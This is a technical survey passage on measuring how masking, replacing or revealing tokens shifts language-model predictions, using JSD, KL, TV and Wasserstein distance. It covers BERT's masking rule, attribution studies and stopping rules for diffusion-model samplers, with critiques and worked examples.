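Li and colleagues make the most detailed case against Wasserstein distance for language models. To find which sentence of a source text an answer depends on, they prefer JSD, which also did better in their experiments. Their main objection is that a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens has no natural distance between its tokens. Choosing one adds an assumption unrelated to the model's probabilities, and a different embedding, layer or amount of smoothing can change which sentence ranks first.

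Even a carefully chosen table gives each pair of tokens one fixed distance, but a word's meaning depends on its context. After "She took the train to", Paris is close to Lyon. After "Helen left Sparta with", Paris is a Trojan prince and is closer to Hector. Many tokens are also only fragments of words; "Mar", for example, could be the start of Marseille or of Mars. Li and colleagues add that distances between embeddings tend to be similar. If nearly all the distances are about 0.9, then by the inequality above W is close to 0.9 × TV, and the heavy computation needed for W adds almost no information beyond TV.

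The cost of moving probability between tokens could also depend on context. Le and colleagues do something similar when they compare a student model's text with a teacher model's. Part of their cost comes from the models' final layers, where a token's representation reflects the text around it. But they compare only tokens that are already in the two texts. A next-token distribution covers every token that could come next, and the model would have to process 152,000 different continuations to get such a representation for each one. Li and colleagues also consider it circular to use a model's internal representations to judge how much its own output has changed.

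Lyon is close to Paris in meaning, but it is still the wrong answer to a question about the French capital, and better embeddings wouldn't change that. If the aim is to find the words that the correct answer depends on, replacing Paris with Lyon is as much of a failure as replacing it with Party, so a Wasserstein distance of 0.14 understates the damage. TV and JSD are better for this purpose because they treat the two replacements alike. The token distances of 0.2 and 1 are suited to measuring whether the model still predicts a French city.

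Nguyen and colleagues avoid most of these objections by defining distances between the possible answers instead of across the whole vocabulary. On a scale from 0 to 9, a rating of 7 is closer to 9 than 3 is, regardless of any embedding. In another of their experiments, the model has to choose between four definitions of a word, labelled X, Y, Z and T. The letters have no useful distance from one another, so the researchers embed the text of each definition and use the distances between definitions as the distances between letters. This still involves choosing an embedding, but there are only six pairs of definitions, few enough for a reader to check every distance.

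This works only when the researcher can list the possible answers in advance. For open-ended text, Nguyen and colleagues suggest sorting responses with similar meanings into a limited number of groups. Someone then has to decide which responses count as similar, which is the same difficulty Li and colleagues raise about tokens.

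## Replacing one token with the true word, a mask or a random word

A researcher can find out how a single word affects a model's predictions by running the model on the same text three times, first with the true word, then with a mask token in that position and then with a random word there. Each run produces a next-token distribution, and the researcher can compare any two of the three.

### What each pair measures

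The distance between the ground-truth run and the masked run measures how much the true word adds to the prediction. In the running example, Paris has a probability of 0.8 when "capital" is visible and 0.1 when a mask hides it, so the high probability of Paris depends on that word. The distance reflects only information that the rest of the text doesn't supply. If the sentence also mentioned the Eiffel Tower, the model might predict Paris even with "capital" masked, and the distance would be close to zero.

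The distance between the ground-truth run and the random run reflects both the removal of "capital" and the addition of "birthday", which points towards a party.

Neither the masked run nor the random run contains "capital", so the distance between them gives a rough estimate of the effect of the misleading word alone. The estimate is imprecise because a mask can affect the prediction in ways unrelated to missing information, especially in a model trained on few masks. A random word may also be the wrong part of speech, or it may make the whole sentence look like garbled text, which makes the model more likely to predict further garbled text.

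Subtracting one distance from the other doesn't isolate the effect either. In the example, the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.557 between every pair of runs. Subtracting the ground-truth-to-mask distance from the ground-truth-to-random distance therefore gives zero, although the masked and random runs are 0.557 apart. With the token costs from the previous section, the Wasserstein distances from the ground-truth run to the other two are 0.14 and 0.7. These differ by 0.56, but the masked and random runs are 0.7 apart.

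### A consistency check

By the triangle inequality, each of the three Jensen-Shannon distances must lie between the difference and the sum of the other two. If the masked run is 0.2 from the ground-truth run and 0.3 from the random run, the ground-truth and random runs must be between 0.1 and 0.5 apart. A value outside this range means the calculation is wrong. Perhaps one JSD is in bits and the others in nats, or the program kept a different set of top tokens for each pair.

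The check also works on averages if they all cover the same texts. The mean distances satisfy the inequality, and so do the square roots of the mean JSDs. For example, a published table can't be right if it lists mean JSDs of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.20 nats, because their square roots are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.447, and the largest exceeds the sum of the other two, 0.4. A largest mean of 0.15 would be possible, since its square root is 0.387. Wrong values can also pass the check, for example when a faulty program returns zero for every pair.

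### Predictions at the altered position and elsewhere

A masked language model such as BERT produces a distribution for every position, including positions where the word is visible. In the ground-truth run, the model can therefore copy the word it sees at the altered position. Suppose it gives that word a probability of 1, and the masked run gives it a probability of s. Then KL, TV and JSD all depend only on s. KL from the ground-truth run to the masked run is −ln s, TV is 1 − s, and JSD is 0.075 nats for s = 0.8 and 0.526 nats for s = 0.1. A large value means that the word was hard to guess from its context, but does not show whether the word influenced any other prediction.

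In a model that reads from left to right, the prediction for a position uses only the tokens before it. Replacing a token can therefore change only the predictions for later positions, not the one for its own position.

To find out what a word contributes, researchers need to look at predictions elsewhere in the text. The running example does this by altering "capital" and reading the prediction for the token after it. Copying can still affect these predictions if the text repeats the altered word. For example, changing a character's name at its first mention will change the name the model predicts later.

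### BERT's 80-10-10 rule

BERT's developers used all three kinds of input in training. They selected 15% of the tokens in a text for the model to predict, then replaced 80% of those with masks and 10% with random tokens, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. Masks therefore made up 12% of the text and random tokens 1.5%. People normally fine-tune BERT afterwards, training it further on a particular task with text that contains no masks. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) explain in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* that the random and unchanged tokens were meant to reduce this difference between the two stages.

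The rule also discourages blind copying, because a visible word at a selected position is as likely to be random as original. An ideal model would use Bayes' rule to judge which it is. If the word has probability s given its context and the vocabulary has V tokens, a random draw produces the word with probability 1/V, so the odds that it is original are sV to 1. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. For a word with a probability of one in a thousand, the odds are 30 to 1 that it is original, and the model should copy it. For an implausible word with a probability of one in a million, the odds are about 33 to 1 against, and the model should make nearly the same prediction at that position as it would for a mask.

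Later researchers disagreed about whether the rule helps. Wettig and colleagues trained large models with 40% of tokens selected and compared the 80-10-10 mix with masks alone. After fine-tuning, the mix scored 0.2 to 0.4 points lower on four of five language tasks and 0.2 points higher on the other, so they recommended masks alone. They trained each version only once, so differences this small could partly be chance. Training loss was also slightly higher on random tokens than on masks. Their explanation is that the model has to work out which visible tokens are wrong and make the same prediction whatever random token it sees.

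Liao, Thulke and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result on fine-tuned tasks in *Mask More and Mask Later*. Their design, 3ML, has a large encoder that reads only the visible tokens and a small decoder that then adds the masks and predicts the hidden tokens. They discard the decoder before fine-tuning. One version of the decoder passes information freely between words and masks, while the other passes it from words to masks but no longer among the words. The scores below are averages over three tasks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss on held-out text, so a higher value means the tokens were harder to predict.

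| Masks / random / unchanged | Score, free exchange | Perplexity | Score, restricted exchange | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 88.9 | 9.5 | 88.6 | 9.3 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 88.2 | 15.6 | 87.9 | 15.1 |
| 80 / 20 / 0 | 87.9 | 14.0 | 88.2 | 7.7 |
| 80 / 0 / 20 | 89.0 | 7.1 | 88.2 | 14.8 |

Here the 80-10-10 mix beats masks alone by 0.7 points in both versions. The architecture may explain the disagreement, since both teams trained large models with a similar recipe and selected 40% of the tokens. The 3ML encoder receives no mask tokens. With masks alone, all its training signal comes through a decoder that the researchers later discard. With the mix, the encoder also makes its own predictions for the random and unchanged tokens.

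Liao and colleagues conclude from the perplexities that masks are the hardest kind of token to predict, whereas Wettig and colleagues found random tokens slightly harder. But each perplexity covers all the selected tokens in a mix, including unchanged ones that the model only has to copy. If the model copies those perfectly, leaving 20% of the tokens unchanged lowers a perplexity of 15.6 to 9.0 even if the model gets no better at predicting masked tokens. This accounts for most of the drop to 7.1. The 14.8 in the last row is suspicious, because unchanged tokens should be easy in that version too. The two perplexities may be in the wrong rows, although Liao and colleagues treat the result as real and surprising.

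The training mix matters to the three-way design mainly because it determines what a prediction at a visible position means. Wettig and colleagues measured how much information about the input token remains in each layer. In models trained on unchanged tokens, this information faded in the early layers and returned in the last few, but in a model trained on masks alone, it didn't return. Such a model was never trained to predict tokens at visible positions, so its distribution there is not a sound basis for comparison.

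### Hiding one word and revealing one word

Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox (2026) used the difference between a visible and a masked word to model human reading in *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension*. Many psycholinguists think that reading slows down when people have to keep unfinished parts of a sentence in memory. They usually estimate this load, the storage cost, by counting the words that the grammar still requires. Kajikawa and colleagues calculate it from BERT's predictions instead:

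1. Choose a point in the sentence and mask every word from there on.
2. Run BERT with all the earlier words visible, then again with one of them masked.
3. At each masked position after the chosen point, compute KL from the prediction with the word visible to the prediction with it masked, and add up the results.
4. Repeat for every earlier word and add up the totals. The sum, in bits, is the storage cost at that point.

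They tested sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The nurse who the doctor who the boy thanked hired greeted the judge," which people find much harder than sentences that use the same words without nesting. Storage cost, summed over the whole sentence, averaged 303 bits for the nested sentences and 251 bits for the others. Across a corpus of 13,263 sentences, storage cost had a correlation of 0.34 with the grammar-based count. It also improved predictions of reading times in all five datasets, beyond what word length, frequency and predictability explained. In four of the five, a higher storage cost went with slower reading, as the theory predicts.

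The number of bits is less reliable than these comparisons, because adding up the changes at each position treats the positions as independent. Suppose an earlier word determines whether the sentence will continue with "Hong Kong" or "New York", which were equally likely without it. The word supplies one bit, but the prediction changes by one bit at each of the two positions, so the method counts two. Kajikawa and colleagues call the assumption strong and unrealistic. The number of masks also reveals how much of the sentence is left, which a human reader doesn't know. Neither problem easily explains the result for nested sentences, since both versions have the same 13 words.

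Researchers can also mask every word except one. In *Reconstruction Probing*, Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2023) run the model on a whole sentence, such as "Buddy chased the cat", and save its internal representation of "Buddy" at every layer. They then mask all the other words and run the model again, putting the saved representations back at each layer. They compare the prediction of "chased" with a baseline run in which every token is a mask and the model has no information about word order. Any improvement over the baseline has to come from what the representation of "Buddy" contains.

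Their score is the log odds ratio of the true word:

LOR = ln( p/(1 − p) ) − ln( q/(1 − q) )

Here p is the word's probability with "Buddy" revealed and q is its probability in the baseline. The log odds ratio ignores what happens to every other token, so it isn't a distance between distributions. It can also be large for a word that remains very unlikely. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a log odds ratio of 6.9 but shifts less than 0.1% of the total probability. In the experiments, the true word was among the top ten predictions only 22.1% of the time for BERT and about 8% for two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

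Across 10,000 sentences, revealing a word helped most in predicting words close to it or directly connected to it by grammar. Most of the gain came from the word itself and its position. For RoBERTa and DistilBERT, putting back the saved representations generally did no better than revealing the plain word, and often did worse. Kim and colleagues warn that this may be a side effect of the method, because the models were never trained on transplanted representations.

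### When one token makes almost no difference

The distance can also be too small to interpret. In *Beyond Intermediate States*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of an image matter to models that read both images and text. Such a model divides the image into patches and turns each into a visual token, which it processes along with the words. LLaVA-Next, one of the models they used, had 576 of these tokens per image. They replaced one visual token at a time with padding, which carries no content, and measured the JSD between the model's next-word predictions before and after.

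For most patches the JSD was between 0.000001 and 0.00001. Even a JSD of 0.00001 means that less than half a percent of the probability moved. Yang and colleagues worried that computational error could account for differences this small, and they couldn't find a sensible threshold to separate important patches from unimportant ones. The values are probably tiny because neighbouring patches show much the same thing, so the model loses little when one disappears. The same happens with words whose meaning the rest of the text repeats.

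They therefore split the experiment in two. First they gave the model only a three-by-three block of patches and replaced the middle patch. Then they gave it the whole image and replaced all nine patches of the block. Their final score is the JSD from the small block plus 16 times the JSD from the whole image.

Over 6,400 patches from 100 images, this score averaged about 0.004, and it was no lower for patches that received less attention. This was the main finding, because many methods for speeding up such models discard those patches. The score is no longer a JSD. It could in principle reach 17 × ln 2, or 11.8 nats, and it depends on the weight of 16 that the researchers chose. They also computed each JSD over only the 20 most likely words. A patch can score high because it matters within its own small block, even if it adds little to the model's understanding of the whole image.

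### All three substitutions in one experiment

None of the studies described here makes all three substitutions and reports both JSD and Wasserstein distance. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* by Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) comes closest, but it replaces internal tokens instead of words and scores the results by accuracy. Its models answer questions about images. Before answering, they generate a few "latent" tokens, which are lists of numbers that are supposed to represent the relevant detail of the image. The researchers replaced these tokens with correct ones computed from the right part of the image, with tokens from an unrelated image, with zeros or with random noise, and also tried leaving them out.

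The replacements correspond roughly to the true word, a random word and a mask. In the existing models they made little difference. One model, LanteRn, answered 79% of the questions correctly with the correct tokens, 78% with tokens from an unrelated image and 79% with zeros. To check that the test could detect an effect, Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn on images in which they had blacked out the relevant region, so that only the latent tokens contained the answer. Accuracy was then 75% with the correct tokens, 61% with tokens from an unrelated image and 59% with zeros. Tokens from an unrelated image did no more harm than zeros. Accuracy may hide a difference, however, because the model could give quite different wrong answers in the two cases. Comparing the distributions with JSD would show whether they differed, and Wasserstein distance, with a suitable distance between answers,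 could show how far apart the wrong answers were.

The same study shows that replacing tokens can make a model seem to need them when it doesn't. At an early stage of its training, a model called Monet scored 76% with its own latent tokens, 41% with zeros in their place, and 78% with the tokens left out. Leaving them out removes at least as much information as setting them to zero, so the zeros themselves must have caused the drop to 41%.

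### The out-of-distribution objection

The main objection to the three-way design is that masks and random words often make the input out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The prediction may then shift a lot because the input is strange, not because the missing word was important.

The objection applies most clearly to models that learn only to predict the next token, because their training normally includes no masks. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured the problem in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* by replacing between 10% and 50% of the words in each of a set of film-review sentences. They counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. They tested two versions of the model Gemma, one trained to follow instructions in general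 and one fine-tuned to classify these reviews. The ranges below cover three ways of choosing which words to replace.

| Replacement | Out-of-distribution, instruction-trained | Out-of-distribution, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 93.3–98.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.3–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Word left in place but blocked from the model's attention | 62.6–80.9% | 0–0.1% |
| Word deleted | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
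| Fluent words from another model | 1.3–10.9% | 0.4–2.0% |

For the instruction-trained model, nearly every sentence with masks was abnormal. The figures would probably be lower for a single replaced word. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are only partly reassuring, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain them by fine-tuning erasing some of a model's general knowledge of language. The model may have become worse at recognizing odd text while its predictions are still affected by it.

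The choice of replacement also affected how the study ranked attribution methods, which score how important each word is to a prediction. All the replacements produced similar rankings with the fine-tuned model, but only the fluent ones did with the instruction-trained model. A researcher who used masks with that model could therefore have picked a different method as the best.

BERT is better suited to these replacements because it was trained on both masks and random tokens. But masks made up only 12% of its training text, whereas Kajikawa and colleagues mask everything after the chosen point, which is almost the whole sentence when that point is near the start. Kim and colleagues mask every word but one. If a model was trained with masks but no random tokens, even one random word makes the input unlike its training text.

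#### Training the model on masks

One reply to the objection is to fine-tune the model on masked text so that masks become familiar input, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) do in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They leave half the examples in each training batch intact. For each of the others, they pick a masking rate at random between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens. They tested the method with RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets and found no loss of accuracy on unmasked text, although training took about twice as long.

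Their simplest test is to mask the entire input. The model then has only the text's length to go on, so if it treats masks as missing information, it should do about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, which means the masks themselves were making wrong answers more likely. Models that had trained on masks reached the expected level. In a statistical test on the models' internal activity, partly masked text consistently counted as normal input only for models that had trained on masks.

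The method has a drawback for anyone who wants to explain an existing model, because retraining produces a different model. Madsen and colleagues recommend putting the retrained model into use, so that people study the same model they rely on. They developed the method for masked language models and expect it to be harder to apply to models that only predict the next token. The retraining also doesn't make random words familiar to the model.

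#### Using plausible replacements

The other reply is to replace the word with something that fits the sentence. To produce the fluent replacements in the table, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained a separate language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a sentence so that the result has a chosen label, such as "negative" for a film review. The new sentences read naturally, and few were out-of-distribution even for the instruction-trained model.

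But an editor designed to change the answer replaces "capital" with whatever is most likely to make the model stop predicting Paris, so the shift reflects the effect of a word chosen to mislead as well as the information lost with the original. To measure only the missing information, the replacements should come from the words that could naturally appear in that position, in proportion to how likely they are. This requires combining the results of several replacements.

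### Averaging over replacements

A single random word gives an unreliable result, since "birthday" and "coast" would change the model's predictions in different ways. Researchers therefore use several words and either compute the JSD for each replacement and average the values, or average the distributions and compute one JSD.

Suppose the ground-truth run gives probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for Paris, Lyon and Party. One replacement gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Each has a JSD of 0.310 nats from the ground-truth run, so the mean JSD is also 0.310. The average of the two distributions is (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), and its JSD from the ground-truth run is 0.275.

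The JSD of the averaged distribution is never larger than the mean JSD, because shifts in different directions can cancel out, partly or completely. Suppose the ground-truth run gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, one replacement makes the first answer certain, and another makes the second certain. The averaged distribution then equals the original, so its JSD is zero, while the mean JSD is 0.216 nats.

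KL, TV and Wasserstein distance follow the same rule, but averaging the distributions first can lower one without lowering the others. In the Paris example, it lowers KL from 1.456 to 1.363 nats. TV stays at 0.7 and Wasserstein distance at 0.42, because both replacements take probability away from Paris and neither offsets the other's changes.

The mean JSD measures how much a typical replacement changes the prediction. The JSD of the averaged distribution measures how far the original prediction is from one made without knowing which of the replacement words is in the text. A paper should state which it reports and how many replacements it used. With one replacement, the two values are the same. As the number of replacements grows, the JSD of the averaged distribution tends to fall towards its final value, so using too few tends to overstate it. The triangle check from earlier in this section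 also requires the same method for every pair.

Averaging the distributions has a close connection to masking. In an ideal masked language model, the prediction with a mask is itself an average over all the words that the mask could be hiding:

q(t) = Σ_w P(w) p_w(t)

Here P(w) is the probability of word w given the rest of the text, and p_w is the prediction with w in place. When the formula holds, the difference between the visible and masked runs reflects only missing information. Random words drawn evenly from the vocabulary don't give this average, because they count absurd words as heavily as sensible ones. A model that only predicts the next token has no mask, so the researcher would have to run it with every possible word and take a weighted average of the results. Kajikawa and colleagues rejected this for their measure because it would take too much computation.

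The formula also provides a test of whether a mask merely hides a word. Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so q(t) can't be smaller than the term for the true word. In the running example, Paris has a probability of 0.8 with "capital" visible and 0.1 with it masked. If the mask merely hides the word, the model must give "capital" a probability of at most 0.125 at the masked position. If the model instead gave "capital" 0.5, Paris should have a probability of at least 0.4 in the masked run, and a value of 0.1 would mean that the mask had also changed the prediction in some other way.

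## Filling in masks step by step in diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model generates text by starting with a row of mask tokens and replacing them with words over many steps. Because each step changes the model's input, researchers can compare its predictions at the remaining masks before and after a step to measure the effect of the new words, without designing a separate experiment.

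### How the model generates text

The model receives a prompt followed by a fixed number of masks, for example 256. Generation then works as follows:

1. The model runs once and predicts the hidden token at every masked position, giving a probability to each token in the vocabulary.
2. A decoding rule, the sampler, picks one or more positions, usually those where the top token has a high probability, and replaces their masks with predicted tokens.
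3. The model runs again on the new text, which changes its predictions at the remaining masks.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no masks are left.

Most samplers never revise a token once they have filled it in, so early mistakes are permanent. Training masks a random share of the tokens in real text, and the model learns to predict them. This share varies widely, whereas in BERT's training it was always about 12%. Most of the studies below use LLaDA, which was trained from scratch in this way, and Dream, which started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary left-to-right model.

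In the running example, suppose the text is "From Marseille she took the train to the French", then a mask, a comma and another mask. The prediction at the second mask is 0.1 for Paris, 0.8 for Lyon and 0.1 for Party. If the sampler fills the first mask with "capital", Paris rises to 0.8, Lyon falls to 0.1 and Party stays at 0.1, so the JSD between the two steps is 0.310 nats. The JSD is calculated the same way when a researcher masks a known word, but here the model supplied "capital" and there is no ground-truth token to check it against.

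Filling many masks per step is faster but more likely to cause errors. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) points out that the model gives a separate distribution for each mask, not a joint distribution over all of them. If a place name is equally likely to be Hong Kong or New York, filling both masks at once can produce "Hong York". A sampler therefore needs a way to tell which predictions are ready, and some positions are ready sooner than others. *CAI-DLLM* (2026), for instance, counts a position as stable when its top token has stayed the same for three steps in a row.

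### LESS: waiting for a prediction to settle

Mohamed, Shang and Vazirgiannis (2026), in *LESS Is More*, use JSD to make this decision. Their sampler, LESS, fills in a position only if it meets three conditions:

- The top token has a probability of at least 0.75.
- The same token was on top at the previous step.
- The JSD between the predictions at the two steps is at most 0.040 nats.

To save computation, LESS takes the eight most likely tokens from each step, combines the two lists and merges all other tokens into one symbol, which gets the remaining probability.

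Merging tokens can lower the JSD but never raise it. JSD measures how much one sampled token reveals about which of two distributions it came from, and merging removes the information about which of the leftover tokens was sampled. Suppose one rare token's probability falls from 0.05 to almost zero while another's rises from almost zero to 0.05. Separately, they add about 0.035 nats to the JSD. Merged, they have a probability of 0.05 at both steps and add nothing. Merging leaves the JSD unchanged only if the probabilities of all the merged tokens grew or shrank by the same factor.

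The error therefore always makes a prediction look more settled than it is. It is at most ln 2 times the average leftover probability of the two steps, so if that average is 2%, the error is at most 0.014 nats. *Focus on the Core* gives the same limit for a cruder shortcut, which keeps only the current step's top tokens and drops the rest without a leftover symbol. That shortcut can also miss a token that was likely at the previous step but is no longer among the top tokens.

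The threshold of 0.040 nats is fairly loose. The bounds that connect JSD to TV imply that a step that moves less than 5.8% of the probability always passes, and one that moves up to 28% may pass. The test doesn't distinguish between a model becoming more certain and one becoming less certain. If the top token rises from 0.75 to 0.95 at the expense of a single rival, the JSD is 0.042, so LESS waits another step.

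Small changes can also add up to a large one. Lyon's probability could fall from 0.8 to 0.1 while Paris's rises from 0.1 to 0.8 in three steps, each with a JSD just under 0.040. The confidence condition guards against this, because neither city reaches 0.75 after the first or second step.

#### Speed and accuracy

Mohamed and colleagues tested LESS on seven benchmarks of maths, code and general knowledge. They compared it with each model's standard sampler, which always takes 256 steps, and with KLASS (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method that fills in a position when its top token is likely enough and the KL divergence between its predictions at recent steps is small. The table gives the average accuracy and average number of steps.

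| Model | Standard sampler | KLASS | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 63.3%, 256 steps | 63.5%, 85 steps | 65.2%, 64 steps |
| LLaDA-8B | 56.6%, 256 steps | 57.0%, 87 steps | 57.4%, 77 steps |
| LLaDA-1.5-8B | 57.8%, 256 steps | 57.4%, 92 steps | 57.9%, 73 steps |

LESS used 72.1% fewer steps than the standard sampler, with no loss of average accuracy. Part of the saving comes from stopping early. On Dream, LESS fills at most one position per step, so it can't fill 256 positions in 64 steps and must usually be stopping once the answer is complete.

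On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, LESS cut Dream's time per problem from 19.45 to 5.16 seconds, a speed-up of 3.8 times. This fits a separate count of about 64 model runs per problem. But in the main results, Dream takes 106.5 steps with LESS on the same benchmark, which would suggest a speed-up of about 2.4 times.

#### How much the JSD condition contributes

Mohamed and colleagues also removed the conditions one at a time on two models and four maths and code benchmarks. Without the JSD condition, accuracy changed by −1.2 to +1.4 points, with an average drop of 0.2 points. Keeping the JSD condition took 8% to 18% more steps. Removing the confidence condition cut LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.8% to 9.6%. Most of LESS's success therefore comes from the confidence condition, and the evidence that JSD improves accuracy is weak.

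JSD alone did badly, scoring 30.9% on GSM8K with Dream and 7.0% with LLaDA. A prediction can stay the same because nothing relevant to it has appeared yet. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that LLaDA's predictions at masks far from the visible text collapse towards tokens that are common everywhere. If the model keeps predicting a comma at a distant mask, the JSD between steps is close to zero, even though the comma may be wrong.

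JSD alone also failed partly because its threshold was loose. Kim, Hong and colleagues tested KL alone, requiring it to stay below 0.001 over two comparisons. LLaDA then solved 74.5% of the GSM8K problems in 156 steps, close to the 75.1% it reached by filling one position at a time. Since JSD is at most half of KL, their limit keeps JSD below 0.0005, which is 80 times stricter than LESS's threshold of 0.040. The failure of JSD alone therefore shows that 0.040 is too loose without a confidence condition, but it is little evidence of how a stricter JSD rule would do.

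### Mutual information limits the average shift

New words should change a prediction only if they carry information about it. *Focus on the Core* uses this idea to limit the JSD between predictions at different steps.

Suppose a step reveals the words r with probability P(r), and let p_r be the prediction at a remaining mask once those words are visible. In an ideal model, the prediction before the step, q, is the average of p_r over all possible r, weighted by P(r).

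The mutual information I between the hidden token and the revealed words is the average KL from the later predictions to the earlier one:

I = Σᵣ P(r) KL(pᵣ‖q)

Since JSD(pᵣ,q) ≤ ½ KL(pᵣ‖q) for every possible r, averaging both sides over r gives

Σᵣ P(r) JSD(pᵣ,q) ≤ ½ I

If the revealed words have nothing to do with the hidden token, I is zero and the prediction shouldn't move at all.

*Focus on the Core* wrongly states the limit for every single step instead of for the average. Suppose the first mask in the running example hides "capital" with probability 0.05, and that "capital" is always followed by Paris and any other word by Lyon. The mutual information is 0.199 nats, so the limit is 0.099. If the step reveals "capital", the probability of Paris rises from 0.05 to 1 and the JSD is 0.593, six times the limit. If it reveals another word, the JSD is only 0.018. The average JSD, weighted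 by the probability of each case, is 0.046, which is below the limit.

The paper then replaces the mutual information with the uncertainty that would remain about the token if every other token were visible. In this example that uncertainty is zero, because the first word determines the second, so the formula would imply that the prediction can't change. The correct replacement is the uncertainty before the step, since the new words can't remove more uncertainty than there was. The paper uses the formula to argue that only tokens that are inherently hard to predict have unstable predictions, but the token in this example is easy to predict from the full text and its prediction still jumps.

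The limit on how far a prediction can shift in a single step depends on how probable the revealed words were. Because q is an average that includes pᵣ, q(t) is at least P(r) pᵣ(t) for every token. KL(pᵣ‖q) is therefore at most ln(1/P(r)), and the JSD is at most half of that. If a step reveals one word with probability 0.75, no other prediction should shift by more than 0.144 nats. A larger shift means that the model isn't averaging correctly over the words that the mask could hide.

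*Stability-Weighted Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (Wu and Huang, 2026) gives a similar limit using KL and correctly states it as an average. Wu and Huang conclude that a prediction that has just changed still depends on hidden text, so the sampler should wait. But their theorem concerns the text that was hidden before the step, including the words the step revealed. In the example above, once "capital" is visible, Paris is certain and depends on nothing else. Their sampler would still penalize Paris for one step, because it multiplies the confidence score by exp(−5 × KL).

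In the paper's tests, adding the penalty to a sampler that fills several positions at once raised LLaDA's score on GSM8K from 31.5% to 67.3%. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, it lowered Dream's score in two of three versions.

### Masking influential words again

The method in *Focus on the Core* treats a large JSD as a sign of an important word and doesn't depend on the faulty proof. At every step it updates a running average of the JSD at each position that already has a word. It masks the eight positions with the highest averages, runs the model again and combines the logits of the two runs:

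new logit = z_visible + 0.3 × (z_visible − z_masked)

This raises the scores of tokens that the eight words made more likely and lowers the scores of those they made less likely. It uses the comparison of a visible word with a masked one to steer the text rather than to explain it.

LLaDA solved 42.7% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test, when the researchers used JSD to choose which words to mask. It solved 38.4%, or seven fewer problems, when they used a grammatical rule that picked nouns, numbers and names. On MBPP, it scored 40.4% with JSD and 35.0% with the grammatical rule. These results suggest that JSD is a better guide than the grammatical rule for code, where keywords such as "return" matter more than nouns.

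The JSD values themselves are harder to interpret because the method measures predictions at positions where a word is already visible. The training loss covers only masked positions, so the model never learned what to predict at visible ones.

### Extra masks as distractors

The limits above assume that a mask only hides a word. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* states this assumption in its theory, where predictions depend only on the visible tokens. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the number of masks changes but the visible text stays the same.

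They gave the models multiple-choice questions with an unstated rule, such as "choose the adjective", which the models had to work out from 10 examples in the prompt. These were mixed at random with 40 examples of an unrelated task about numbers. Each answer was a single letter, so the researchers put one mask where the letter belonged, added more masks after it and ran the model once. They scored only the first mask, so mistakes at the others couldn't affect the result. They used 16 combinations of tasks, with 1,000 questions each.

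LLaDA's accuracy fell steadily as the number of masks grew, by up to 23 percentage points for the base model and 27 for the version trained to follow instructions. The number of masks has no bearing on which of three words is an adjective, though it might reasonably indicate how long the answer should be. The two versions of Dream lost 6 and 8 points with about 20 extra masks. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that Dream is more robust because it began as a left-to-right model, in which masks had no role.

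Several further experiments narrow down the cause:

- **Dots instead of masks.** Appending a long row of dots cost LLaDA at most 3 points in the base version and 10 in the instruction-trained one. Repetition alone therefore explains only part of the loss. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the dots came after a closing bracket that the model could see, while the extra masks hid that bracket.
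- **More unrelated examples.** The loss for LLaDA generally grew as the researchers added number tasks, which suggests that masks make it harder to find the relevant examples. A wider comparison of tasks gives only weak support, with correlations of about −0.15 between how much a task gains from more examples and how well it withstands extra masks.
- **Sensitivity to each token.** The researchers calculated how strongly a small change in each input token would affect the answer's logit. In LLaDA's base model, the average was 0.234 for the extra masks and 0.005 for other tokens. But Dream's base model had an even higher value for masks, 0.282, and lost little accuracy, so this kind of sensitivity doesn't predict how much masks will harm the answers.
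- **Filling in the masks.** When the model filled in the extra masks over 40 steps, most of the lost accuracy returned, especially if it started with the most confident predictions.

The size of the effect also depends on the task. The instruction-trained LLaDA was much less sensitive to the number of masks on questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

#### Training a model to ignore the number of masks

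To reduce the problem, Piskorz and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on pairs of inputs that had the same prompt and partly masked answer but different numbers of extra masks. Their loss has two parts. The first rewards correct predictions for both inputs, and the second is the TV between the two predictions at each masked position in the answer. The TV part trains the model to make the same predictions however many masks follow. The first part is necessary because a model could also make its predictions identical by ignoring the question.

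Accuracy became much less dependent on the number of masks, though some dependence remained. When the models filled in their answers over a few steps, the gap between the best and worst accuracy, as a share of the best, fell from 15.5% to 7.9% for the base model and from 27.5% to 17.0% for the instruction-trained one. Fine-tuning with the first part alone didn't have this effect, so the improvement came from penalizing the distance between the distributions.

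Masks therefore affect a model's predictions even when the model has seen them throughout its training. Part of the base model's decline may come from unfamiliar input, since random masking rarely produces a long visible text followed by a long block of masks. But the instruction-trained version shows a similar decline, even though this layout is not unusual for it.

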